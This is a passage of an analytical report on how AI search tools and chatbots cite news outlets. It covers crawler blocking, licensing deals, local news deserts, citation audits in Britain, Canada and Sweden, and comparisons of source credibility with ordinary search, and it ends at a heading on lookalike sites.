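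Other counts also show more blocking among prominent sites. About a quarter of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with a tenth of the top million, according to research cited in *When Search Eats the Web* (2026). Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) that reputable news sites kept adding AI crawlers to their robots.txt files between September 2023 and May 2025.

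One might expect this to help small outlets. If the big newspapers leave, their places in the answers ought to go to someone else.

### What a block costs the blocker

Zhou and colleagues tested whether blocking reduces visits before asking where the lost visits went. They used Perplexity, which had the longest record of visits and which many sites had blocked at different times. For a newspaper that blocked Perplexity in August 2024, for example, they compared the change in its referrals from Perplexity with the change at sites that hadn't blocked it. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that referrals to the two groups would have kept moving together without the block. They had done so in the months before, which makes the assumption more plausible.

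In a comparison of 7,736 sites over 37 months, blocking cut a site's referrals from Perplexity by 46–48%. This range comes from three versions of the calculation, which gave estimates between −0.61 and −0.65 on a natural-log scale.

It is a little surprising that the fall wasn't larger. Some sites counted as blocking Perplexity even though they blocked only one of its two crawlers. Perplexity may also have reached some pages through outside companies, as it may have done with the BBC.

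### Where the displaced visits go

To follow the lost visits, Zhou and colleagues sorted the sites into five tiers by the visits they got from ordinary search in 2022. For each site and month they calculated

E = (search visits of same-tier sites that have blocked Perplexity) / (search visits of all same-tier sites)

leaving the site itself out of both sums. They then estimated how a site's referrals from Perplexity changed as E rose, after allowing for its own block and for blocking by sites with similar factual ratings and politics. If the estimated effect of E is γ, a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies referrals by e^(0.1γ).

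Across all tiers, a 10-point rise in blocking by outlets of similar size went with a 52% rise in referrals (γ = 4.16). The increase was 17% when the blocking was by outlets with similar factual ratings, and only 4% when it was by outlets with similar politics. The size effect came almost entirely from outlets at the top. The percentages below are based on the estimates for each tier.

| Size tier | γ | Change in referrals when E rises by 10 points |
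|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | 6.99 | +101% |
| Second-largest fifth | 3.24 | +38% |
| Middle fifth | 1.26 | +13% |
| Second-smallest fifth | 0.10 | +1% |
| Smallest fifth | −1.50 | −14% |

The loss for the smallest sites is uncertain, since a second version of the calculation gives a gain of about 9% instead. Neither version shows a large gain for them when sites of their own size block Perplexity.

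When a large newspaper blocks an AI search engine, concentration can rise. Suppose Perplexity sends 100 visits to each of five national newspapers and two to a county newspaper. One national newspaper blocks Perplexity and loses 48 visits, which the other four share equally. Those four now have 112 each, the blocker has 52, and the county newspaper still has two. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, rises from 1,984 to 2,099.

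This is probably because the best substitute for a national newspaper's article is usually another national outlet's article on the same story. If the *New York Times* blocks a system, CNN still has a report on the secretary of state. The county newspaper probably doesn't, and its report on the maternity ward wouldn't help someone asking about Washington. The data don't show which questions led to the visits, so Zhou and colleagues couldn't test this directly.

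The 52% figure is hard to take literally. If sites that together receive 10% of a tier's referrals block Perplexity and each loses 48% of its own, that frees 4.8% of the tier's referrals. If the other sites shared those in proportion to their existing visits, each would gain about 5%, a tenth of the estimate. The average site could gain far more only if the freed visits went mainly to the tier's less-visited sites, which would spread visits more evenly within the tier.

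Perplexity was gaining users while blocking spread, which may account for some of the difference. If its referrals to large sites grew faster in percentage terms than its referrals to small ones, the calculation could wrongly count that growth as displaced visits. As a check, Zhou and colleagues randomly shuffled the sites' sizes, factual ratings and politics 100 times, and the size effect disappeared. But shuffling would also remove a difference in growth between large and small sites. The finding that small outlets gained little is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much large outlets gained.

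### What happens to a publisher's total traffic

Perplexity supplies a small part of most publishers' visits. If it sent a newspaper one visit in a thousand, losing half of those visits would reduce the newspaper's traffic by 0.05%. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found a much larger loss in total visits.

They also used a staggered comparison, this time of 30 newspaper publishers in the period before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. About three-quarters had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. In the six weeks after a publisher first blocked any AI crawler, including those used for training, its weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that hadn't blocked one.

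| Source of traffic data | Estimated effect (log scale) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 |
| Comscore household panel | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 |

The Comscore figures come from people's browsing, so a drop in them can't be just the loss of blocked bots from the count. But the interval around the Comscore estimate includes zero, and so does the one around Semrush's. When Zhao and Berman followed publishers for longer, the effect stopped being statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

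The cause is also unclear. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people remembered to visit them directly. But the change happened within six weeks in 2023, which seems fast for this explanation. ChatGPT's search engine didn't launch until autumn 2024, and blocking a training crawler can affect only models trained afterwards. Publishers might have changed something else at the same time, although Zhao and Berman found that other changes in the robots.txt files didn't explain the result. They also found no sign that publishers blocked because their traffic was already falling.

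In a wider sample of 500 news sites, the loss appeared among the 50 largest, but there was no clear effect on the next 50. For sites ranked 101st to 500th, the estimate was slightly positive, with an interval from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 14%. That range is too wide to show whether blocking would hurt a small publisher. Traffic estimates for small sites are also less accurate.

### Who gets a licensing deal

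Some publishers have instead arranged to be paid for access. In December 2023 OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German owner of *Bild*, *Welt*, Politico and Business Insider. The deal covered both training and the use of current journalism in ChatGPT's answers, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT could summarise paywalled articles, with credit and a link, according to a post on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI partners with major news publisher Axel Springer*.

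By November 2024 OpenAI's partners also included the Associated Press, Reuters, Condé Nast, the *Financial Times* and *Le Monde*, according to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2024). These are all established outlets or their owners. Papaevangelou and colleagues describe an OpenAI programme for "select, high-quality editorial partners". At the time, *Le Monde* was the only French publisher with a contract, and France's press associations had asked, without success, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others for agreements covering more of their members.

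AI companies have practical reasons to sign licensing deals with large publishers. One contract with Axel Springer covers several newsrooms, while signing up several hundred county newspapers would take several hundred negotiations. Deals therefore go to outlets that AI systems would probably cite often even without a deal, which makes it hard to tell how many citations a deal adds.

### Do deals raise citations?

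A licensing deal could increase an outlet's citations without changing how the system ranks sources, by opening a paywall or leading the publisher to remove a block so that the system can use the full article. The AI company might also rank its partners higher. A licensed outlet can be heavily cited for either of these reasons or for neither.

*The Guardian* has a deal with OpenAI, and ChatGPT cited it in 58% of answers in IPPR's test. But Google's Gemini cited it in 53%, which the OpenAI deal can't explain. *The Guardian* is also free to read on the web, which would help it on any system that can fetch its pages.

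The German evidence for an effect is stronger. In Agora's study, ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the other nine outlets in its top ten combined, while the other four systems each preferred a public broadcaster. Welt.de received 382 citations across the whole study. If nearly all of them came from ChatGPT, they made up close to half of ChatGPT's 777 citations. According to Fink & Fuchs, the study lists the Axel Springer deal as one possible factor. The cause must be particular to ChatGPT, but it could be access to paid articles, its search index or a deliberate preference.

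*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the cause because it compares answers from the ordinary ChatGPT website with answers from the API, which software developers use to access OpenAI's models. Over five weeks, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions from German-speaking countries. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the main figures.

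| Share or rank among cited sources | ChatGPT website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Welt.de and Bild.de together | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of Welt.de | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of Bild.de | 5th | 158th |
| Public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

The website and API versions come from the same company and presumably draw on similar information about *Welt*'s reputation, so reputation alone can't explain a gap of sixty places in its ranking. The website cited well-known news outlets more often in general, while the API cited more encyclopedias and specialist sites. That general difference explains only part of the Axel Springer outlets' advantage, because their share was more than six times as high on the website as in the API, while the public broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high.

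The remainder could come from the contract, but OpenAI hasn't explained how the two versions differ. The website may have access to Axel Springer's paid articles while the API doesn't. In that case, the deal would have raised citations by opening the paywall, without changing the ranking. To test whether a contract changed the ranking itself, researchers would need to compare an outlet's citations before and after the deal began with those of a similar outlet that was equally accessible throughout. None of these studies has figures from before a deal.

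### What is on offer to small publishers

If licensing deals do raise citations, outlets without deals miss both the payment and the prominence. Tobitt quotes IPPR's warning of "a risk of locking out smaller and local news providers". IPPR proposes collective licences, under which one organisation negotiates for many publishers.

A collective agreement wouldn't necessarily pay small publishers much. In France, Google's earlier payments for using news in search gave the *Le Monde* group €1.5 million a year and *La Voix de la Haute-Marne*, a local newspaper, €12,500, according to figures from 2021 that Papaevangelou and colleagues cite. *Le Monde* also has far more readers and journalists, so the gap doesn't prove that Google paid the local newspaper less per article.

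Other schemes are open to publishers that can't negotiate alone. The RSL Collective, a non-profit founded in September 2025, seeks to license content from websites of any size. It is modeled on the societies that collect royalties for musicians. In July 2025, Cloudflare began a private test of "pay per crawl", which lets a site set a price for each page and refuse crawlers that don't pay. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a marketplace that pays publishers according to how much AI systems use their work.

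Payment by use favours outlets whose pages AI systems fetch often. If a county newspaper charged one cent a page and crawlers fetched 10,000 pages a month, it would earn $1,200 a year, less than a month's pay for a reporter. It could charge more for its report on the maternity ward while no other outlet had the story, but once a national newspaper with a licensing deal published its own version, an AI company would have little reason to pay for the original.

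## What happens to local and new outlets in AI answers

AI systems can't cite local newsrooms in places that have none. *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), from the Medill Local News Initiative at Northwestern University's journalism school, lists 238 American counties with no locally based professional news outlet. That is 26 more than a year earlier, the largest one-year increase in at least five years of the initiative's annual counts. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed. About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004.

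The initiative attributes the closures to weak print advertising, slowing digital income and higher costs, including a nearly 18% rise in newsprint prices. AI search may have affected digital income, but it did not cause the rise in newsprint prices.

New outlets are opening, though not always where the old ones closed. Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) counts 287 local news start-ups between 2022 and 2026, including 75 in the past year. Claremont McKenna College's summary of Medill's 2025 findings put the vast majority of start-ups in metropolitan areas. In southern Illinois, this year's closures left a 130-mile stretch across five counties with essentially no local journalism. The nearest regional daily, the *Southern Illinoisan*, has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. If a hospital there closed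 its maternity ward, an AI system might find no local report to retrieve.

Another 1,524 counties had only one news outlet in 2025, usually a weekly newspaper (Dudley, 2025, *America's news deserts grow as more local newspapers close*). If that outlet blocks AI crawlers, AI search tools have no other local source to use.

Britain has fewer such gaps. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Local News Report 2025* (2025) counted 37 local authority districts, about one in ten, without a dedicated local outlet, and 4.4 million people live in them. American figures are a poor guide to other countries. Reuters Institute's *Local news* (2025) attributes the size of the American decline partly to the unusual past strength of local media there, which parts of Asia never had.

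An outlet can also survive but report less. *Is local news actually hollowing out?* (Kunova, 2026) reports that a six-year study of Reach, Britain's biggest local newspaper group, found that original local reporting was being squeezed out of its outlets. If an AI system doesn't cite one of these outlets on a council story, the outlet may not have covered it.

### A test on 100 British towns

In autumn 2026 the British firm Searchable published the largest test described so far in this report of what AI systems cite on local questions. Searchable sells services that help clients appear in AI answers, so it benefits when publishers worry about being missing from them. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports the results.

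Searchable asked ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews 20 questions about each of 100 towns and cities. The questions covered crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, local events and where to find local news. The firm used 30,000 prompts, so it presumably ran each of the 10,000 combinations of question, place and AI tool three times. The answers contained 244,725 citations, or about eight each.

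| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: questions for which it went to council or government sources | 81.3% |
| ChatGPT: questions for which it went to local news | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT: local newspapers cited on local queries | 21.2% |
| ChatGPT: national newspapers cited on local queries | 18.8% |
| Crime questions: share supplied by police websites | 57.8% |
| Crime questions: answers in which a police website appeared | 95.9% |

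The 0.9% and the 21.2% can't be percentages of the same total. The lower figure probably covers questions about councils, since Waugh gives it while discussing them, and the higher one covers local questions in general. If so, ChatGPT rarely cites local newspapers on council business but cites them slightly more often than national newspapers on local questions overall. That is still a weak result for local outlets on questions about their own towns. The only local title among ChatGPT's 20 most-cited news sources was Wales Online, which came 18th and covers the whole of Wales.

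If Searchable's towns are typical of Britain, about nine in ten have a local outlet, so a shortage of outlets can't explain much of this. Too little reporting might explain more, for the reason the Reach study suggests.

The test didn't include ordinary search for comparison, so it can't show that AI lowered local outlets' share. Magnusson estimates that local outlets did much better on local searches in Google News than in this test, but Google News shows only news, so a council's website couldn't displace a newspaper there. An ordinary Google search for a planning decision might well put the council first too.

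### When the council is the only source on the council

On many local questions the official site is the best source. Someone who wants to know when a road will reopen needs the council's notice, which a newspaper article would mostly repeat. Cases are harder when the official body has something to defend. A hospital closing its maternity ward will announce a date and a reason. The county newspaper might add that midwives objected, that the hospital's accounts don't support the stated reason, or that the next ward is an hour's drive away. A reader who sees only the announcement won't know that anyone disputes it.

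Officials also learn from local reporters. For *Local news provision and local public service performance*, a British government study, researchers interviewed local journalists and council officials. A slight majority of the officials said local newspapers can alert them to problems they didn't know about. Examples included potholes, fly-tipping and the local causes of homelessness, and one official said a newspaper had warned the council about misinformation that would otherwise have caused a riot. An AI answer drawn from the council's website can't include a problem the council hasn't noticed.

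These are interviews, so they don't show how much difference local news makes. Rebuild Local News, an American campaign group, estimates that a lack of local news adds $1.1 billion a year to borrowing costs for local governments and taxpayers. This is an advocate's estimate, and it concerns places without reporters, not places whose reporters ChatGPT doesn't cite. It would apply to AI search only if the lack of citations eventually caused local outlets to lose their reporters.

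When an AI answer links to the council instead of the local newspaper, no competing outlet gains readers or advertisers. But council meetings, planning and crime are a local newsroom's routine work, so the lost links can affect a large part of what it publishes.

The usual measure of concentration, the HHI, doesn't detect this kind of loss when a study counts only links to news outlets. Suppose a system answering questions about a county links 40 times to the county newspaper, 20 times to each of two national newspapers and 20 times to the county government. The three newspapers' shares of the news links are 50%, 25% and 25%, for an HHI of 3,750. If half of each newspaper's links then go to the county government instead, the county newspaper falls from 40 links to 20, but the HHI stays at 3,750.

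### When a national outlet takes the local outlet's place

Replacing a local outlet with a national one benefits a competitor, and it is most likely to happen on the stories that bring the local outlet its largest audience from outside its area. After the 2025 attack on Heaton Park Synagogue in Manchester, the *Manchester Evening News* had 28 journalists working on the story. *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a speech in which the editor, Sarah Lester, said that the newspaper's coverage appeared on page eight of Google's results, below international publications carrying news agency copy. She said more than 10,000 websites had linked to the newspaper's reporting and Google later apologised.

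This is one editor's account of ordinary search. But an AI system that retrieves its sources from such a ranking would probably never retrieve anything from the eighth page, however highly its model rates the *Manchester Evening News*. The case is also odd, because links from 10,000 sites should have been a large advantage in any ranking based on links. Lester said something similar happened again this year, after police stopped another alleged attack.

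Lester also complained that the BBC follows up local newspapers' stories without adequate credit and then outranks them. She said local publishers had already reported about 70% of the BBC's stories, but she didn't identify the data. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of those stories the BBC took from local publishers, since two newsrooms can cover the same court case independently.

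AI answers about local news can favor national tabloids and magazines over local newspapers. Soon after ChatGPT's search feature launched, a writer at Poynter (2024), a journalism institute in Florida, asked it what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. It linked to the *New York Post*, the *Sun* and *People* magazine, but to none of Florida's largest newspapers. The owners of the three publications it linked to had deals with OpenAI. Adam Fry of OpenAI had said that partners wouldn't automatically get higher priority, and three cities are too few to show that they did.

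Readers in these cases still get journalism, though not always the most complete coverage. The effect on the news market is larger than the effect on readers, because the same national newspaper can replace the local outlet in every town.

### Reporting used without credit

An AI answer can also include a newspaper's findings without mentioning the newspaper. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University measured how often this happens to Canadian outlets. They took 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets, and asked four AI models with web search on about the articles' subjects. The questions were general, such as what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto.

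The first column below shows how often an answer included some of the article's distinctive reporting, such as events, interviewees or findings. The last column shows the results when the question named the outlet and asked for sources.

| Model | Covered the article's distinctive reporting | Linked to any Canadian news site | Named the outlet when asked about it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 95% |
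| Claude | 72% | 66% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 86% |

On the general questions, the models credited the outlet whose article the question came from in only 1–16% of answers. ChatGPT named a Canadian news source in 54% of its answers, more than any other model, but almost never the outlet that had published the article.

An answer counted as covering an article even if it included only part of the reporting, as 57% of all answers did. Only 1.6% reproduced passages word for word. An AI model classified the answers, though a second model from another company mostly gave the same classifications. The source of the facts is more uncertain, because Bridgman and Owen compared each answer with one article, and the system might have found the same facts in another outlet's independent report. About half of the answers that covered an article's reporting also diverged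 from it, as one would expect if they drew on several sources.

Paywalls made little difference to coverage, mostly, it seems, because the models found the same news elsewhere. They covered 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones. In one small check, the researchers asked the consumer version of Claude about a cancelled condo project at a Toronto mall. It gave facts from the *Toronto Star*'s paywalled report but attributed them to *Toronto Life*, which was free. An early Columbia University study, described in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Fails Attribution Test, Misquotes News Sources*, likewise found that ChatGPT often linked to syndicated or plagiarised copies of articles.

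An outlet in this position pays for reporting that reaches readers but gains neither visits nor name recognition. Better reporting may not help, since more original detail gives other sites more to copy and the AI answer more to include. It helps only while no other outlet has the story. Bridgman and Owen found that a paywall works when an outlet's journalism is distinctive enough to have no free substitute, although some models' logs contained direct citations to strictly paywalled pages.

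### Which Canadian outlets the models named

In the McGill audit, Bridgman and Owen also tested two models from each of the four companies without search, using questions based on 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026. For stories from before a model's training cutoff, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of the event. Of those, 92% gave no source, not even a vague reference to Canadian media.

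When the models did mention outlets, they either named one as the source of a fact or recommended some for further reading.

| Outlet | Named as a source | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| CBC News | 238 | 1,972 |
| *The Globe and Mail* | 93 | 1,206 |
| CTV News | 26 | 1,149 |
| *Toronto Star* | 10 | 133 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | 1 | 3 |
| All outlets | 761 | 6,845 |

CBC News, *The Globe and Mail* and CTV News received 63% of the recommendations. Their shares alone give an HHI of about 1,420, so the whole list is at least as concentrated as one split equally among seven outlets. But the pooled figures hide large differences between companies. Grok made 95% of the mentions in the first column. Claude made 71% of those in the second, usually when it didn't know the answer and suggested where to look, so the recommendations mostly reflect which outlets Claude associates with Canadian news.

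The *Toronto Star* did poorly for a newsroom of its importance, and the Postmedia chain's newspapers in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver hardly appeared. Free access may have helped CBC and CTV, but because web search was off, it could have done so only through the training text.

The regional newspapers' absence is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers chose each day's most widely covered stories from the social media posts of 79 national outlets. The *Calgary Herald* isn't an obvious source to recommend to someone asking about a national cap on student visas. Bridgman and Owen note that they didn't test local coverage, so the audit can't show whether models would recommend local outlets to someone in Calgary asking about local news.

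### An outlet with no record

Southern Illinois Source, a non-profit, launched in October 2026 to cover the counties that lost their newspapers. It started with a $100,000 grant and plans to employ students and freelancers. Few sites link to it yet, current models' training text can contain little or nothing about it, and rating organisations have had hardly any time to assess it. Each of these was a disadvantage in the ranking systems and experiments described earlier, and a new outlet has all three.

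ChatGPT's search system may also put new outlets at a disadvantage. Search Engine Land reports that an outside analyst, Mohanadasan, inspected two days of network traffic from one ChatGPT account and found that each web result carried one of four labels. Results labeled "Labrador" included established publishers and reference sites, and they dominated a second analyst's test. If Labrador is a list of approved sites, a new newsroom probably isn't on it. But Mohanadasan found that another label, "Bright", was more common for local queries, so a new local outlet may find it easier to appear in results than a new national one. The evidence is thin, about 1,240 records from a few dozen searches, and OpenAI could change the system at any time.

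The Source has an advantage over a start-up that works alone because it belongs to Capitol News Illinois, a non-profit news service that shares its stories with outlets across the state. A report on a hospital in Anna could therefore appear on the site of a newspaper that search engines and models already recognize. But an AI system may then cite the newspaper instead of the Source. Partners could reduce this risk by linking back to the original, which would also give the new site some of the links it lacks.

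The Searchable and McGill figures don't show how much an outlet's age matters. Searchable included less established sites as well as long-standing newspapers, but new outlets also tend to be small, which could equally explain a low citation count. Bridgman and Owen didn't compare start-ups with older outlets, or non-profit newsrooms with commercial ones. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would need to compare new outlets with old ones of similar size that covered the same stories in the same places. Medill's 287 start-ups would be a natural sample of new outlets.

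### Smaller languages and countries

AI systems can rarely cite an outlet even when it is large in its home country. Researchers at Karlstad University in Sweden asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in English, German, Swedish, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Copilot favoured professional journalism but relied disproportionately on British and American outlets such as the BBC and *The Economist*, whatever the language of the question, according to the university's *New Study Reveals How AI Search Engines Reshape Access to Political News* (2025).

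The Swedish results were the most lopsided. The researchers wrote in Swedish from a Swedish internet address, yet the answers included none of Sweden's major commercial news outlets, which had covered the election. Copilot often cited Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead. The researchers attribute the absence to the publishers' decision to block AI crawlers. If they are right, the small language made the effect of blocking worse, because far fewer outlets can supply a substitute report in Swedish than in English.

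Being cited didn't always benefit an outlet. Almost 40% of Copilot's citations to professional news media credited the wrong source, contained a factual error, or both. Copilot might do better on a Swedish election, since an election in Taiwan is foreign news in Sweden.

Australian outlets have a similar problem in English, so language can't be the whole explanation. A study of Copilot's news summaries found that they tended to favour dominant international sources and sideline independent and regional media (University of Sydney's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*). Koskie, the researcher, suggests giving AI companies incentives to build users' location into their systems. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users share their device's location for better answers about local news, but the setting is off by default. Google News helped local outlets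 slightly when it began using readers' locations.

The models in the McGill audit left out sources about equally often for Canadian stories in French (81% of responses) and in English (82%). But French-language outlets appeared in only 10% of the responses to the French stories. The *Journal de Montréal*, one of Quebec's most widely read newspapers, received 48 mentions in total, while CBC News received 2,210. In a small check with web search on, neither ChatGPT nor Claude found a French article from Radio-Canada, and they found one from La Presse Canadienne only through its English version.

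### Small outlets that gained

AI search has sometimes favoured small sites over large local newspapers. The same Florida searches that missed the state's biggest papers returned two real estate blogs, St. Pete Rising and Miami Condo Investments. A blog mostly about new buildings in one city can match a question about that city more closely than a newspaper's front page. Such blogs are useful to readers who want to know about a new tower, but they are unlikely to cover subjects such as the school board.

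In another of the McGill checks, ChatGPT's answer to a question about Indigenous rights included links to *The Tyee*, an independent online magazine in British Columbia, and MBC Radio, an Indigenous broadcaster in Saskatchewan. Both specialize in a subject that many larger newsrooms cover only occasionally. This is a single answer, but it fits the older finding from web search that small sites have their best chance with narrow questions.

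AI answers can cite even a tiny site with hardly any record. When NPR asked ChatGPT about a congressional race in Michigan, it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories. The Beacon only looks like a local newspaper, and all 16 stories were about one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026).

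## Whether favouring known outlets keeps out unreliable sources

The Kalamazoo Beacon appeared in ChatGPT's answers, although a preference for known outlets should have kept it out. Researchers disagree about how well such a preference protects readers. Some find that AI search leads people to more reliable sources than ordinary search does, while others find the opposite.

### The case for relying on reputation

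An AI system can use an outlet's past accuracy as evidence about a story without checking the story itself. A system answering a question about a maternity ward, for example, can't phone the hospital. It can compare several articles, but they will agree if they have all copied the same mistake.

Suppose a newspaper's reports are right 95% of the time and another site's 70% of the time. The newspaper writes that a hospital ward will close in March, and the site writes that it will stay open. If their errors are independent, the chance that the newspaper is right and the site wrong is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. Exactly one of them must be right, so the probability that it is the newspaper is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or about 89%.

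A record of accuracy is also harder to fake than an article. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, published by Axios in 2025, describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that spreads false claims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. State-backed propaganda outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and adapt their articles to search engines, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from 167 fake local news sites created by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who had fled to Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories in a third of their responses. A system that cited only outlets with long records of accuracy would not have cited any of these sites.

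That test used questions about stories already known to be false, so it doesn't measure how often people get such answers in ordinary use. Reliable outlets also seldom write about events that never happened, so an AI search has few sources to draw on besides those repeating the false story.

The argument supports favouring accurate outlets, including a small weekly newspaper that is right 95% of the time. It supports favouring famous outlets only if they tend to be more accurate. In Yang's data, Google's models cited indiatimes.com, the home of the *Times of India*, more than any other news site, but the ratings Yang used classed it as low-quality.

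### Do AI systems choose more reliable sources?

Zhou and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check's factual-reporting scores, which run from 0 for the most reliable sites to 10 for the least. They averaged the scores of 8,082 news and media sites, weighted by each site's share of visits. In 2025 the average was 2.50 for visits from conventional search and between 1.68 and 2.18 for visits from the five AI platforms, an improvement of 13–33%. Among the AI platforms, Perplexity had the most concentrated visits and the best average, while Grok had the least concentrated visits and the worst average.

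Readers may have to give up variety to get reliability, but five platforms are too few to establish that. Gemini did worse than ChatGPT and Claude when Zhou and colleagues considered concentration and reliability together. Perplexity's history is also evidence against a trade-off, because the average reliability of its referrals fell slightly as they became more concentrated between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Highly rated publishers were blocking its crawlers during much of that time.

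Part of the improvement may come from academic journals, which get a far larger share of visits from AI platforms than from search. If journals score 0.5 on average, raising their share from 1.7% (as in search) to 13% (as on a typical AI platform) would improve the overall average from 2.50 to about 2.27, even if readers' news sources were no better than before.

Zhou and colleagues found stronger evidence of filtering when low-rated sites blocked Perplexity. A 10-point rise in blocking among these sites was associated with a fall of about 5% in referrals to the others in the group. In other groups, sites gained referrals when similar sites blocked Perplexity. Zhou and colleagues infer that the visits lost by the low-rated group went to more reliable sites.

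Yang looked only at news citations and found that few went to low-quality outlets. Among citations to outlets with a rating, the high-quality share was 96.2% for OpenAI's models, 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. Perplexity comes last here but first in Zhou and colleagues' data. Both results can be correct, because Yang counted links to news outlets in spring 2025, while Zhou and colleagues counted a full year's visits to a wider range of sites. Yang had no figures for ordinary search, so the high shares don't show that AI did better than ordinary search.

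Aral and colleagues made that comparison for Google and found that AI Overviews cited significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones than the ordinary results for the same searches. Yang describes a similar finding by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who used more than 80,000 queries from 11 countries with elections that year. The AI search tool they tested returned more low-quality content than Google News, but they built it themselves from GPT-4o and a news database, so it may not represent commercial products.

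In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) retested Aral and colleagues' result. They ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines several existing ratings. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The table compares the average score of the sources in AI Overviews with that of the ordinary results for the same searches.

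| Ordinary results included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three links | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five links | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten links | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The AI Overview figures differ slightly between rows because each row leaves out searches with no rated link to compare. The sources in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the first page as a whole, but less credible than the page's top links. Half of the links on the first page went to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14% of the links in AI Overviews. Someone who usually clicks the first result would therefore not get better sources from the AI Overview, but someone who scrolls down might.

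AI Overviews were also less concentrated. Their ten most-cited sites supplied 29.7% of links, compared with 54.5% on the first page of ordinary results. More credible sources came with less concentration because the sites that dominated the first page were mostly not news outlets. Nearly 30% of the sites cited in an AI Overview didn't appear on the first page at all, and these had a slightly higher average score than the other cited sites.

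### How the same links can look better or worse

Part of the disagreement could come from how the studies scored credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check sorts sites into high, medium and low credibility, and Aral and colleagues counted medium sites as low. A site with occasional lapses therefore counted the same as one that promotes conspiracy theories. Zhou and colleagues instead averaged numerical scores, so a medium site could lower the result less than a low one. The two methods could therefore produce different rankings of the same systems.

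| System | High | Medium | Low | Medium and low together | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 2.10 |
| AI search | 76 | 23 | 1 | 24% | 1.99 |

The same citations make AI search look worse by Aral and colleagues' method and better by Zhou and colleagues'. Aral and colleagues don't report medium- and low-rated sites separately, so their results can't show whether this happened.

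The studies also weighted links differently. Aral and colleagues gave every link in a set of results the same weight, so a link that nobody clicks counts as much as the first result. Zhou and colleagues left unclicked links out of their measure. If users avoid dubious links, a system can cite more of them and still send most of its visitors to reliable sites.

The two studies also used different searches. Aral and colleagues used existing collections of English-language searches, while Xu and colleagues used whatever Americans were searching for that day, just over half of which was about sports. Google could also have changed its choice of sources between the studies, since Aral and colleagues collected their last results in November 2025, four months before Xu and colleagues began.

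The result may depend more on which sites are compared than on which rating is used. When Xu and colleagues compared only sites that Media Bias/Fact Check also rates, AI Overviews scored higher than the whole first page, by 0.133 on the combined score and 0.106 on Media Bias/Fact Check's. They then compared only sites covered by another rating, which estimates a news site's reliability from the links between sites. On these sites, the lead on the same combined score was only 0.005, and the difference on the link-based rating was not significant. Changing the set of sites was therefore enough to remove most of the lead, probably because the smaller set left out most social media.

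None of these studies compares commercial chatbots with ordinary search on news questions alone. There is fairly good evidence that AI systems mostly cite well-rated news outlets, but weak evidence that these outlets make up a larger share of AI citations than of top search results.

Reliable sources also don't guarantee accurate answers. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited. They found no support for 11% of the claims, though some of these may have come from social media pages that the researchers didn't collect, and without those the rate could be as low as about 5%. In 2.7% of cases, a cited page contradicted the claim. The credibility of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them.

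### Lookalike sites in the 2026 elections

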